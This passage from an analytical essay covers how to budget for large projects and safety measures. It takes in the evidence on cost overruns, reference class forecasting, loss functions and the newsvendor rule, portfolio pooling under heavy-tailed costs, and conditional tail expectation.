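The percentiles on a project's own S-curve, which a planner might prefer to an uplift from other people's projects, have a poor record. Smart compared the risk analyses of 10 projects with their final costs and found that 8 had cost more than the stated P90. If the curves had been right and the projects independent, 8 or more of the 10 would exceed P90 about once in 2.7 million such comparisons. Ten projects are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from 44 to 97 percent, far above the 10 percent expected if the P90s were accurate.

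The figure appears in Acquisition Talk's *Why are analysts complicit in cost and schedule growth?*, a blog post that quotes Smart. It probably comes from Smart's conference paper *Covered with Oil* (2011), which compares past risk analyses with final costs. Its abstract reports "significant differences" but gives no count.

Another widely cited figure, that estimates called P50 behave like the 12th percentile, comes from a different comparison. Cost analysts usually claim to estimate at the 50th percentile, which would mean that about half of all programmes finish at or below their estimates. In *What Percentile Are We At Now (And Where Are We Going?)*, Coleman, Druker and colleagues (2009) found that only 7 to 16 percent did so in their historical data, and they settled on 12 percent. This tests point estimates, some of which may never have come from a risk analysis, so it doesn't show that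 any particular S-curve was wrong.

NASA's record is similar. Prince (2017), in *Being Certain about Uncertainty, Part 1*, found that only 24 of 158 projects finished without cost growth, which puts the typical estimate at about the 15th percentile. An estimate would have had to be about 50 percent higher to reach the 70th percentile.

Part of the problem is how planners add up component costs. *The Quantitative Risk Management Imperative* (Smart, 2020) gives an example of a project with six components. Adding up their median costs gives a total with only a 20 percent chance of being enough, because the costs are skewed towards high values, as in GAO's aircraft example. Coleman and colleagues describe another error, treating component costs as independent. With 100 equal components, each with a standard deviation of 30 percent, independence would reduce the standard deviation of the total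 to 3 percent. In practice, a late design change or a shortage of engineers raises many component costs together, so the total varies far more.

Analysts also face pressure to narrow the range. Prince, who managed a NASA cost office, writes that a P95 of three times the point estimate can frighten customers, who may ask the analyst to remove it. With the narrower interval, the safety measure's P95 is still ten times its median. An analyst would find that hard to defend to a sponsor, even if it were right.

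More recent missions suggest that calibration can improve. *The Efficacy of NASA's Joint Confidence Level Policy* (Prince, 2019) lists three successive cost figures for each mission, which appear to be an early estimate, the baseline at formal approval and the latest cost. On average, costs rose by 24 percent from the first figure to the third but fell by 2.7 percent from the second to the third. If that reading is right, most of the growth came before formal approval. However, an average near zero doesn't prove that the upper percentiles were right. One mission came in 26 percent above the second figure, and another 41 percent below it.

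### Why estimates are low

Budzier and colleagues argue that honest error can't explain the overruns. Honest errors should scatter around zero and shrink as estimators learn, but nearly all the nuclear projects overran, and overruns at power plants did not fall over time. They conclude that the cause is optimism, deliberate understatement or both.

The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Even an honest estimate of the most likely cost is usually too low, and choosing the projects that look cheapest can produce overruns even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose that nuclear costs were lognormal with a σ of 0.72 and that every estimator reported the most likely cost. The median overrun would be about 67 percent and the 80th percentile about 205 percent, almost exactly the figures in the Swiss forecast. But about 24 percent of the projects would have come in below their estimates,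 whereas at most 4 percent did. Honest reporting of the most likely cost could therefore explain much of the upper half of the distribution, but not why so few projects came in below their estimates. Optimism could explain that, but so could the tendency of programmes and contractors to spend whatever the budget allows, which Acquisition Talk describes.

The failure to learn is harder to explain away, because estimators who repeatedly saw their figures fall short could have raised later ones, whatever had made the early ones too low.

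The evidence for optimism includes a survey in *The Uniqueness Trap*. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Each additional point was associated with a cost overrun 5 percentage points higher. The researchers compared the 59 projects rated 7 or above with 6,219 others in a database and found a similar project in the same organisation or industry for each. One manager gave a 10 to the installation of a standard warehouse package because it was the first in the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed the package at nearly 1,000 other sites.

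They conclude that believing a project is unique causes overruns, because managers who believe this don't learn from other projects. The survey supports only a weaker claim, since overruns may have made managers more inclined to call their projects unique.

Budzier and colleagues rely mainly on incentives as evidence of deliberate understatement. Politicians who approve a project have often left office by the time the bill arrives, interest groups promote projects that others will pay for, and contractors can gain more from winning a tender than they lose in penalties for a low bid. These incentives are real, but optimism would produce the same low estimates, so the overruns alone can't show whether the understatement was deliberate. Accounts from inside the profession help a little. Coleman and colleagues report that estimating errors raised costs by an average of 8.7 percent in development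 and 3.1 percent in production, and that they rarely saw an error in the other direction. They add that errors are not truly errors if they always favour the person making them.

Managers often blame cost overruns on changes of scope, meaning changes in what the project is supposed to deliver. The consultants who updated the British uplifts think this could explain why early estimates have longer upper tails, since a typical project sees no major change and a few see very large ones. Budzier and colleagues accept that scope changes raise costs but consider them a symptom, because planners know that scope tends to grow and still leave it out of the estimate. That view is fair when the original design could never have done the job, but less fair when a client later decides to buy something bigger, since the extra money then pays for extra benefits.

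A planner can apply an uplift without settling this dispute, provided that the causes of past overruns are still present. The cause matters more once estimators know to expect an uplift. An optimist will probably produce the same estimate as before, but a sponsor who deliberately understates costs can lower the base estimate to cancel the uplift.

### Measures without a close precedent

In 2004 a Swedish official had to work out how much the nuclear industry should pay towards dismantling its reactors and storing the waste, and asked Flyvbjerg for help. Flyvbjerg had no data on decommissioning and thought the project had no precedent. The official proposed using Flyvbjerg's figures for roads, railways, bridges and tunnels as a floor, assuming that decommissioning would be at least as risky. Payments could start at that level and rise as more evidence came in. Flyvbjerg and colleagues present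 this as proof that planners can learn from other projects even when their own is unprecedented.

Later data suggest that the floor was valid as a lower bound but very low. The highest British transport uplift at P80 in 2004 was 57 percent. In the Swiss forecast, the P80 uplift was 202 percent for the nuclear class, which contains power plants and waste stores but no decommissioning projects. A fund that collected the base estimate plus the transport uplift would have had about half the nuclear P80 cost. This may be acceptable if the payers can make up the difference later, but the Swiss owners may no longer exist by then.

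Unfamiliar or difficult projects don't always overrun by more than familiar ones. In the Swiss study, the 20 mines deeper than 300 metres had a median overrun of zero, compared with 16 percent for roads in the British data. Before treating a class's overruns as a minimum for a new project, a planner needs a reason to think that the class's estimates were more reliable than the new estimate.

The choice of class can also decide the answer. A deep repository is a nuclear project, but it is also a deep hole in the ground. Multiplying the same base cost by the median overrun of each group that Budzier and colleagues considered gives very different forecasts:

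| Reference class | Projects | Median overrun | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines deeper than 300 m | 20 | 0 percent | CHF 8.2 billion |
| Other underground mines | 11 | 33 percent | CHF 10.9 billion |
| High-level waste stores | 11 | 40 percent | CHF 11.5 billion |
| Nuclear power plants | 194 | 68 percent | CHF 13.8 billion |
| Low- and intermediate-level waste stores | 11 | 73 percent | CHF 14.2 billion |

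The official estimate of CHF 12.4 billion is too low as a median if the project's costs follow the record of power plants, but generous if they follow that of high-level waste stores. Power plants outnumber waste stores by almost nine to one in the team's reference class, so the headline figures mostly reflect how much power plants overrun.

The team defends its choice by noting that the tests found no significant difference between the nuclear groups, but a test can easily miss a large difference when a group has only 11 projects. The same tests also found no significant difference between the shallower mines and either kind of waste store, so by that standard the comparison with the waste stores would have qualified those mines for the class. The shallower mines differed significantly only from the power plants, and narrowly (p = 0.047), and in the pooled comparison, which the power plants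 dominate. The team had a better reason to leave out the deep mines, which differed significantly from both kinds of store.

More data don't always settle which reference class to use. The British P50 uplift for rail fell from 40 to 19 percent when the class grew from 46 projects to 355, although P80 barely changed. For bridges and tunnels, the median overrun was 51 percent in the six British projects and 20 percent in the worldwide class of 117. The Department for Transport's consultants recommend the worldwide class because they consider fewer than 20 projects too few. That minimum is sensible for estimating a median, but it does little to make a P95 estimate reliable, because only one project in a class of 20 would be expected to exceed P95.

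If no past project is similar enough to the new one, Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest dividing the new project into parts that have precedents. This could help with a safety measure made of familiar components such as transformers or buildings. But the uplifts for the parts would not cover the cost of integrating them, and an unprecedented system may be most likely to go wrong at that step.

Some evidence suggests that the method works on ordinary projects. The consultants' 2020 review for the department lists studies in which it gave better forecasts than conventional estimating for a hydropower dam and, especially at early stages, for 420 buildings in Turkey. In two other studies, of nine and ten British offshore wind farms, it raised the chance of finishing on time and on budget. The consultants sell such forecasts, but they also say the method outperforms others only when the past projects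 are similar, large enough and numerous enough. They expect the best results from combining it with a bottom-up estimate.

The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* describes British rail estimates that included uplifts and contingency as reasonably accurate, with an average increase of 7 percent across the stages of development. This is encouraging for railways, but an average can't show whether one project in five exceeds P80. Nine wind farms are too few to show this either, because about two would be expected to exceed even a perfect P80, and chance could easily produce none or four. None of these studies tests the method on a measure that nobody has built before. A planner who uses the method for such a measure should therefore forecast from several defensible classes of past projects and treat the spread between the forecasts as part of the uncertainty.

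## Choosing a budget by the cost of being wrong

A planner with a perfect S-curve must still authorise a single sum, which will almost certainly be too high or too low. The best sum depends on how much harm each error does. Statisticians describe that harm with a loss function, which assigns a penalty to every combination of budget and actual cost.

### Which error each figure minimises

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains which estimate has the lowest expected penalty under different penalties for error. If the penalty is the size of the error, the median is best. If the penalty is the square of the error, so that missing by $2 billion is four times as bad as missing by $1 billion, the mean is best. If the penalty is proportional to the error but the rate differs for underestimates and overestimates, a percentile is best. A request for a "best estimate" is therefore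 ambiguous without a stated penalty.

Gneiting demonstrates the danger by simulating forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knows the process behind the prices and gives the true mean every day, while another always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the second forecaster has a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) because the price is usually well below its mean. The first forecaster does better when the errors are squared before averaging.

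Percentage errors can mislead even more. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting summarises, 44 to 52 percent of respondents judged forecasts by the error as a percentage of the actual outcome. Judging estimates this way favours severe underestimates, because an underestimate can be off by at most 100 percent, while an overestimate can be off by any amount. For a lognormal cost, the best estimate under Gneiting's general formula is the most likely cost, which is only about $140 million for the safety measure with the narrower interval. If the error is instead a percentage of the estimate, as in most reports of cost overruns, the best estimate is e^(μ + σ²), or about $7.1 billion. Two offices that both ask their estimators to minimise the percentage error could therefore receive honest estimates that differ fifty-fold.

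### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers usually study unequal penalties through the newsvendor problem, in which a newspaper seller must order the day's copies without knowing how many people will want one. Unsold copies are worthless, and each missing copy is a lost sale. Hu and Szmerekovsky (2017), in *Project Portfolio Selection*, show that setting a single project's budget is an analogous problem.

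Let u be the harm done by each dollar the budget falls short, and o the harm done by each dollar that sits idle. An authority has set a budget B and is considering one more dollar. F(B), the height of the S-curve at B, is the probability that B is already enough. With probability 1 − F(B) the project needs the extra dollar, which then prevents harm u. With probability F(B) the dollar sits idle and does harm o. Adding it is worthwhile as long as

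u × (1 − F(B)) > o × F(B)

As the budget grows, the left side shrinks and the right side rises. The authority should stop when they are equal, which happens at

F(B) = u / (u + o)

*Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) states the same rule for a seller's stock, and *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) suggests using it to decide how many servers to allocate to a computing job. Only the ratio of u to o matters. For the safety measure, the rule gives these budgets:

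| u to o | Percentile | Budget, factor of 10 each way | Budget, factor of 100 each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | P50 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 to 1 | P75 | $2.6 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 4 to 1 | P80 | $3.25 billion | $10.6 billion |
| 9 to 1 | P90 | $6.0 billion | $36 billion |
| 19 to 1 | P95 | $10 billion | $100 billion |

With the narrower interval, the mean of $2.7 billion falls at the 76th percentile, so it is the right budget only if the ratio is near 3 to 1. With the wider interval, the mean falls at the 92nd percentile and is the right budget only if the ratio is about 11 to 1. An authority that always budgets to the mean therefore acts as if shortfalls become more harmful when its estimators are less certain.

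The ratio doesn't have to be exact. Suppose a missing dollar does $1 of harm and an idle dollar does 25 cents. With the narrower interval, the expected harm is $1.70 billion at P80, $1.72 billion at the mean, $2.02 billion at the median and $2.55 billion at P95, so the choice between P80 and the mean hardly matters. With the wider interval, compared with authorising P80, authorising the mean adds about $4 billion to the expected harm and authorising the median adds only about $1 billion.

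The rule also gives an answer when the mean is infinite, because it weighs only the next dollar, and the harm from one dollar is finite. This helps with the objection in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) that a single forecast of a heavy-tailed quantity is uninformative. Taleb and colleagues suggest treating anything with a tail index of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, which would cover IT projects and the Olympics but not NASA missions. That is a good reason to distrust a mean calculated from past projects, but a weaker objection to a budget, since an authority has to name a sum whether or not anyone can forecast the cost. Taleb and colleagues themselves approve of the Dutch practice of building dykes for extreme sea levels instead of average ones. The height of a dyke is also a single figure, and the Dutch choose a high one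 because a dyke that is too low does far more harm than one that is too high.

### What a missing dollar costs

When a safety measure runs short of money, people stay exposed to the hazard for longer, and stopping and restarting the work adds to the cost. The measure may also lose political support and never be finished.

NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope for finding asteroids that could hit Earth, gives a rough idea of the restart costs. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the project needed $174.2 million in fiscal year 2023 but received $90 million. Between May 2021 and November 2022, its estimated lifetime cost rose from at most $991 million to $1.6 billion, and its launch slipped from 2026 to 2028. Renegotiated contracts alone added $136 million.

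Bloomberg Government's *NASA Plans Cuts, Delay for Mission to Find Dangerous Asteroids* describes a planning document that projected $400 million in extra lifetime costs after a cut of $80 million to $90 million in one year's funding, or nearly $5 for each dollar cut. The mission's director, Amy Mainzer, expected contractors and universities to drop work that would be hard to restart, with no guarantee of getting the same experienced people back.

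An estimate of $5 for u is probably too high if it covers only the restart costs. According to the article, the cut caused only part of the increase, and NASA missions often become more expensive before formal approval even without cuts. There had also been earlier cuts; SpaceNews reported that NASA had moved $33 million of the project's 2022 money to other projects. But the $5 leaves out the harm of a later launch. Congress had wanted NASA to find 90 percent of asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, and by April 2025 NASA had found about 45 percent.

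The American programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from telephone networks, which the government considers a security risk, had a much larger shortfall. Cybersecurity Dive reported that its estimated cost rose from $700 million in 2019 to $1.9 billion in late 2020, which Congress then provided. The approved costs came to $4.98 billion, partly because Congress had made more carriers eligible. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, could therefore pay the carriers first in line only 39.5 percent of their costs (FCC, 2024). Nearly 40 percent of participants said they could not finish without more government money. Some warned that they might have to shut down their networks, which could leave some rural areas without their only mobile provider.

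### What an idle dollar costs

An authority that gets unspent money back loses only what the money could have done in the meantime, but that loss can be large. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) calls unspent contingency an inefficient use of funds, and found that some estimates in its sample were too high with contingency included. GAO warns that budgeting many projects to a high percentile can limit how many an agency can fund.

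When a safety agency budgets too much for one project, the projects that go unfunded may also be safety measures. Suppose each dollar of shortfall causes $5 of harm, and each unused dollar keeps another agency from funding a measure that would prevent $5 of harm. The ratio of the two harms is 1 to 1, so the right budget is the median. To justify a high percentile, the planner therefore has to show both that the hazard is serious and that the money would do less good elsewhere.

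### When the assumptions fail

The derivation treats the harm from a shortfall as final, but an authority can often add money later. If money added later did as much good as money set aside at the start, u would be zero and there would be no reason to set anything aside in advance. But GAO notes that extra money can take many months to arrive, that the delay can itself raise costs, and that the money may come out of other programmes. The FCC approved the carriers' applications in July 2022, but Congress didn't authorise the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024. The option to add money later therefore lowers u, and with it the right percentile, only to the extent that the authority can deliver the money quickly.

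The FCC programme also suggests that a firm promise of money may be worth nearly as much as cash. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) shows that carriers had certified completion for 53 of 126 applications by June 2026. By the end of May, the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than the original $1.9 billion. Claims lag behind the work, so this doesn't show that the original sum would have been enough. But it suggests that some carriers were held back more by doubt about whether the rest of the money would come than by a lack of cash.

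This approach also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the shortfall, but a half-built barrier may protect nobody. In 2007 the US Department of Energy approved a cost estimate of $4.8 billion for a plant to dispose of weapons-grade plutonium. By 2012 the department had spent about $3.4 billion, according to GAO, and the contractor said it needed about $4 billion more. ENR's *Halted MOX Plant Prompts Project Management Scrutiny* reports that the estimate eventually reached $17.2 billion. The department cancelled the unfinished plant in 2018.

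Suppose the safety measure brings its $20 billion of benefits only if someone finishes it, and that the authority will never add money. An extra dollar now helps only if it is the one that completes the work. If the work remains unfinished, the dollar is wasted, and if the budget was already enough, the dollar sits idle and does 25 cents of harm as before. With f(B) as the height of the probability curve at B, and money in billions of dollars, the best budget satisfies

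20 × f(B) = (1 − F(B)) + 0.25 × F(B)

This gives about $7.0 billion with the narrower interval (the 92nd percentile, more than twice P80) and about $5.2 billion with the wider one (the 72nd percentile, half of P80). The budget is lower with the wider interval because each further billion adds too little to the chance of finishing when the tail is very heavy. *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) finds a similar reversal for a cautious seller who doesn't know the exact distribution of demand. As the possible tail gets heavier, the best amount to stock first rises and then falls back towards the mean.

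All-or-nothing protection also affects how an authority should divide too little money. Hu and Szmerekovsky find that funding many projects below the ideal level works better than funding a few at the ideal level. That makes sense when underfunding only raises a project's chance of an overrun, but not when the project is certain to run out of money. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau and Office of Managing Director Announces Additional Congressional Funding* (2024) reminded carriers that they had to remove all the equipment even if they had received only part of the cost. The programme could have used the same money to pay some carriers in full and clear their networks completely.

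Harm can also grow faster than the shortfall, for instance if sponsors tolerate a small overrun but abandon the measure after a large one. Suppose the penalty is the square of the error and counts shortfalls four times as heavily as surpluses. The best budget is then an expectile of the cost distribution, which for the safety measure is about $5.4 billion with the narrower interval and $160 billion with the wider one. A budget of $160 billion is far too large for benefits of $20 billion. The squared penalty produces it because the penalty grows without limit, while an authority can limit its losses by stopping.

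Huber loss is a gentler option that squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) describes its use at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology as a compromise between squared and absolute error. For a measure that the authority can abandon, the penalty should flatten even more, because the harm can't exceed the lost benefits plus the money already spent.

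A larger budget may also raise the cost of the work. Kujawski, an engineer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, sums this up as "money allocated is money spent", and the National Academies' *The Owner's Role in Project Risk Management* (2005) observes that relatively few projects return leftover contingency. The S-curve then depends on the budget, since work that could have cost $1 billion will cost $3.25 billion if the manager has that much to spend. If the extra spending achieves nothing, each spare dollar does a full dollar of harm instead of 25 cents. The 4 to 1 ratio falls to 1 to 1, and the right budget falls from $3.25 billion to $1 billion.

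## What means and percentiles leave out

An agency that pays for several projects has to combine their budgets. Using means makes this easy because the mean total cost is the sum of the projects' mean costs, whether those costs are independent, rise together or offset one another. Garcia and Wallace (2011), in *Budgeting to the Mean*, count this among the main reasons for using the mean. Percentiles are guaranteed to add up this way only when all the costs always rise and fall together.

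In *The Sum of the Sandbags Doesn't Equal the Sandbag of the Sum*, Savage imagines ten managers with independent yearly costs that average $10 million each. Every manager asks for the 90th percentile, $11 million, so the requests total $110 million. If the costs are normally distributed, the company could cover its combined costs with 90 percent confidence by budgeting $103.2 million. Under that assumption, the chance that it needs more than $110 million is about one in 40,000.

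### The portfolio effect

Cost analysts call this the portfolio effect. Savings on some projects offset overruns on others, so the total varies less, relative to its size, than the individual costs do. Suppose n projects have independent normal costs with the same standard deviation s, and the agency budgets each one at z standard deviations above its mean. The combined budget exceeds the expected total by n × z × s, but the standard deviation of the total is only √n × s. The combined budget therefore lies

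(n × z × s) / (√n × s) = z√n

standard deviations above the mean of the total. At P80, where z is 0.842, four projects are enough to reach the 95th percentile.

Timothy Anderson, an American cost analyst, drew attention to this in 2004. Anderson (2010), in *More Trouble With Estimating at the 80th Percentile*, restates the finding: funding every programme at P80 funds the portfolio at P95 or higher, and funding each at the 55th to 65th percentile would bring the portfolio close to P80. Smart reproduces Anderson's example of ten projects with independent normal costs. Their means add up to $13,612 (presumably in millions), and the total has a standard deviation of $1,317, so its P80 is

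13,612 + 0.842 × 1,317 ≈ $14,720

Budgeting each project at its 61st percentile gives exactly this sum. Budgeting each at its 80th percentile would take $16,959, which is above the 99th percentile of the total.

The saving is smaller when project costs tend to rise together. If every pair of projects has correlation ρ, the combined budget lies z√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)) standard deviations above the mean. When ρ is 0.4, ten equal projects at P80 reach the 89th percentile, and adding more projects cannot take the total past the 91st. Cincotta (2008), in *The Percentile Problem*, calculates similar effects but doubts that agencies should act on them while their estimates are too low. In Cincotta's example, the estimate has a mean of $1,000 million and a standard deviation of $100 million, but the true mean is 30 percent higher. The true P80 is then $1,384 million, far above the estimated 98th percentile,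 which Cincotta puts at $1,212 million. P80 budgets put a portfolio of independent projects at roughly that percentile. Cincotta therefore recommends keeping P80 for each project until estimates improve. But in this example, a budget of $1,212 million would have only about a 19 percent chance of being enough. Correcting the estimate with an uplift, as in reference class forecasting, deals with the bias directly.

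The portfolio effect also depends on managers returning money they don't need. Bitten and Hunt (2017), in *Assessing the Impact of Confidence Levels in Funding and Budgeting*, assume that NASA's managers won't. In Anderson's example, if all ten managers spend at least their budgets, $14,720 is enough only when no project overruns. The chance of that is 0.61 to the tenth power, or 0.7 percent, compared with an 80 percent chance that $14,720 is enough when managers return unspent money. The average total cost rises from $13,612 to about $15,800.

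### Smart's reply

Smart argues that normal curves greatly understate the chance of extreme cost growth. In a simulation of the same ten projects, Smart kept the means but replaced the normal curves with Pareto distributions, using the tail index of 3.07 from NASA's missions. Each project then needed a budget at its 77.5th percentile for the total to reach 80 percent confidence. Smart concludes that the portfolio effect is minimal, if it exists at all.

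The rise from 61 to 77.5 exaggerates the change, and the saving in money is a better measure. As an agency adds projects, the average cost per project approaches the mean, so the percentile each project needs approaches the percentile of its mean cost. The mean is at the 50th percentile for a normal cost but at the 70th for Smart's Pareto costs, so even a very large portfolio with Pareto costs would need budgets near the 70th percentile.

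A third curve comes from Smart (2012), *Here, There Be Dragons*, which found that cost growth in a larger set of 112 NASA missions closely followed a lognormal with a standard deviation equal to its mean. The middle row shows the result of applying that curve to the ten projects.

| Cost curve | Percentile each project needs | All ten at P80 | P80 of the total | Saving from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
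| Normal | 61st | $16,959 | $14,720 | 13 percent |
| Lognormal | about 75th | about $19,400 | about $16,900 | 13 percent |
| Pareto, index 3.07 | 77.5th | $15,503 | $14,919 | 4 percent |

Each project needs a much higher percentile under the lognormal curve than under the normal curve, but pooling saves the same share of the money. Under the Pareto curve, the saving is small at P80 but grows at higher confidence levels. The ten separate P95s add up to about $24,300, while the P95 of the total is about $17,000. For tails like NASA's, the evidence supports a warning against relying on the 61st percentile, but not the claim that pooling achieves almost nothing.

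### When one project dominates the total

Pooling can do harm when the tails are heavier. It works when no single cost matters much to the total, a condition that heavy tails undermine. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) describes the principle of a single big jump as the idea that a sum most likely becomes large because one of its terms is large. The principle holds for independent lognormal and Pareto costs. Savings on other projects can't offset such a jump, because a project can save at most its whole budget, while its overrun has no limit.

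Suppose an agency funds ten independent copies of the hypothetical safety measure, each with the wider cost interval, and budgets each at its P80. The total budget is about $106 billion. There is a 39 percent chance that at least one measure alone costs more than that, so the chance that the total budget is enough is at most 61 percent, compared with 80 percent for each measure's own budget. With the narrower interval, the chance that the total is enough is slightly under 80 percent, so pooling the budgets makes little difference.

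Most of the difference comes from whether P80 is above or below the mean. As the number of projects grows, the total budget becomes less likely to be exceeded if the budget per project is above the mean, and more likely if it is below. P80 is above the mean for ordinary projects but far below it for the safety measure with the wider interval.

Smart gives a simpler example without a heavy tail. Two independent projects each cost $100 with a probability of 75 percent and $120 otherwise, so the P70 budget for each is $100. But $200 covers both only if neither overruns, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 percent. The P70 of the total is $220. As before, each project's budget is below its mean cost, here $105.

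When the mean is infinite, every percentile is below it, and adding the percentiles of separate costs can understate the same percentile of their total. Smart gives the example of two independent Pareto costs with a tail index of 0.5 and a minimum of $1. Each has a P80 of $25, but the combined $50 covers the total only 72 percent of the time, and reaching 80 percent takes $99. *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) shows that for independent Pareto costs with an index of 1 or less, the sum of the percentiles is too low at every level of confidence. It also proves that this cannot happen when the means are finite, except in the trivial case where the costs move in perfect step and the percentiles add exactly. The ten safety measures have finite means, so at some level pooling them must reduce the amount needed below the sum of their percentiles, but it starts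 to do so only near the 99th percentile.

This reverses the usual advice about sharing risk. Chen (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, shows that anyone who prefers smaller losses should choose one infinite-mean Pareto loss over equal shares in several. If ten authorities each paid a tenth of ten such bills, each would face a higher cost at every percentile than if it had paid only its own. Real bills have limits, but *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* finds that sharing still raises the cost at any chosen percentile if the limits are high enough. Nobody has shown that the costs of safety measures have tails this heavy, and the evidence is weak even for IT projects. The lognormal example is more relevant because it produces the same failure at P80 with a finite mean.

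### Different risks at the same percentile

A percentile can also mislead when there is only one project. Smart compares four cost distributions that share a P70 of $600:

| Distribution | P70 | P80 | P95 | P99 | Average cost above P70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $600 | $660 | $814 | $944 | $721 |
| Triangular | $600 | $680 | $840 | $930 | $733 |
| Lognormal | $600 | $763 | $1,401 | $2,347 | about $1,060 |
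| Pareto | $600 | $1,424 | $23,677 | $593,341 | infinite |

An agency that budgets to P70 would give all four projects the same money. Each project would have a 30% chance of exceeding that budget, and the extra money needed could be modest or many times the original budget, depending on the project. The Pareto row is extreme, with a tail index of 0.5, and Smart accepts that a government would cancel such a project long before its cost grew several hundredfold. The lognormal is a more realistic contrast, and its P95 is $587 above the normal curve's, though the two budgets are identical.

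The lognormal paradox, in which the riskier of two projects looks cheaper, is a related failure. Smart holds the mean of a lognormal cost at $600 and doubles its standard deviation from $100 to $200. The P55 then falls from $607 to $598 in Smart's figures. (These sums are closer to the 56th percentile; the P55s are about $604 and $593.)

### Conditional tail expectation

Smart's remedy is the conditional tail expectation, the average cost in the cases where a chosen percentile is exceeded. If Q is the cost at percentile p, then

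CTE = E[X | X > Q]

For a cost with a smooth curve, this is also the average of all the percentiles above p. Insurers already use the measure to set reserves, and it forms the basis of the Swiss solvency test. For a lognormal cost it has a simple formula,

CTE = mean × Φ(σ − z) / (1 − p)

where Φ, σ and z have the same meanings as in the earlier lognormal formulas. Smart's example has a mean of $100 million and a standard deviation of $50 million. Its P70 is $114.6 million and its CTE above P70 is $159.7 million, so a project that exhausts a P70 budget will need another $45 million on average.

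The CTE corrects all three failures. It separates the four distributions, as the last column of the table shows. It also rises with the spread of a lognormal when the mean stays fixed. In the paradox, the average cost above P55 rises from about $688 to $772. Finally, the CTE of a total is never greater than the sum of the separate CTEs. For the two projects that each cost $100 or $120, averaging the percentiles above P70 gives $116.67 each, or $233 together, while the same calculation for their total gives $224.

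CTE is mainly used to show how large the average overrun is when a project exceeds a percentile budget. For the lognormal that fits the 112 NASA missions, a project that exceeds its P70 needs 89 percent more than its budget on average. Since three projects in ten exceed P70, Smart expects costs to grow by about 27 percent on average even with well-calibrated P70 budgets. Costs in those missions actually grew by 53 percent on average.

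Setting aside the whole CTE for a single project is harder to justify. For the safety measure with the narrower interval, the CTE above P80 is $9.5 billion, the same as the 95th percentile. With the wider interval it is $245 billion, far more than the measure's expected benefits of $20 billion. Smart suggests that a CTE policy need not cost an agency much more than percentile budgets do, which may be true for a space agency with many moderately risky missions but isn't true here.

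CTE also has the mean's weakness, because both depend on the whole upper tail. For a Pareto cost with tail index a, the CTE is a / (a − 1) times the percentile. That factor is 1.5 at NASA's index of 3.07 and 4.3 at the IT index of 1.3. At an index of 1 or less the CTE is infinite, as Chen and Wang point out, while every percentile stays finite. They mention an alternative that averages only the percentiles between two chosen levels, which is finite for any tail but leaves out the most extreme costs, as does the trimmed mean in the British transport uplifts.

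### Where the mean fails

Garcia and Wallace defend the mean with a coin toss that pays $1 for heads and nothing for tails. They argue that nobody should pay more than 50 cents a toss, because that is the average return over time. No single toss pays 50 cents, so the argument depends on playing many times. An agency can use it for hundreds of road repairs. The argument is much weaker for a safety measure that the agency will build once, and it fails even with many repetitions if the mean is infinite.

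A finite mean can still be very hard to estimate from past costs. Most samples contain none of the rare cases that account for much of the mean, so their averages are usually too low. Taleb and colleagues illustrate this with a lognormal in which 85 percent of observations are below the mean. For the safety measure with the wider interval, the figure is 92 percent. Suppose a planner had records of ten finished measures with exactly that distribution. Their average would be below the true mean of $50 billion about 85 percent of the time. A typical average would be around $10 billion, and the planner would have no sign that the rare, expensive cases were missing.

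When the rare case does appear in a small sample, it can dominate the average. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) notes that even one outlier can shift a sample mean substantially, and that heavy tails make outliers far more common. Without the worst of the 27 Australian tunnels, the average overrun would fall from 46.6 percent to about 36 percent.

Larger samples help only slowly. Taleb, in *The Law of Large Numbers in the Real World*, calculates how many observations give an average as reliable as that of 30 normal ones. For one-sided distributions with power-law tails, the answers are:

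| Tail index | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 1.75 | 79 |
| 1.5 | 737 |
| 1.375 | 8,632 |
| 1.25 | about 1.9 million |

The IT record has 4,677 projects and an estimated tail index of 1.3. By Taleb's calculation, its average is less reliable than the average of 30 projects drawn from a thin-tailed distribution. The comparison is rough because the calculation assumes a particular family of distributions, and because most IT projects finish close to their budgets.

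Taleb recommends estimating the tail index first and calculating the mean from it. In simulations with a Pareto distribution, the ordinary average had about twice the error of this method with 1,000 observations and nearly five times the error with 100,000. The method works well if the tail is a power law, but the estimated mean is very sensitive to the index when the index is close to 1. For IT projects that at least double their cost, changing the index by one standard error (0.2) moves the average cost ratio from 8.7 to either 6 or 22.

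A correct mean may still be the wrong figure to use, because it can depend on costs that nobody would pay. The safety measure's $50 billion mean comes mostly from cases that cost more than five times the value of the benefits. If the authority would stop well before that point, it should expect to spend less than $50 billion, and the relevant mean depends on its spending limit. The same objection applies to the $245 billion CTE. The limit doesn't affect percentiles below it, which is an advantage when nobody knows how the far tail behaves.

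### One large project and many small ones

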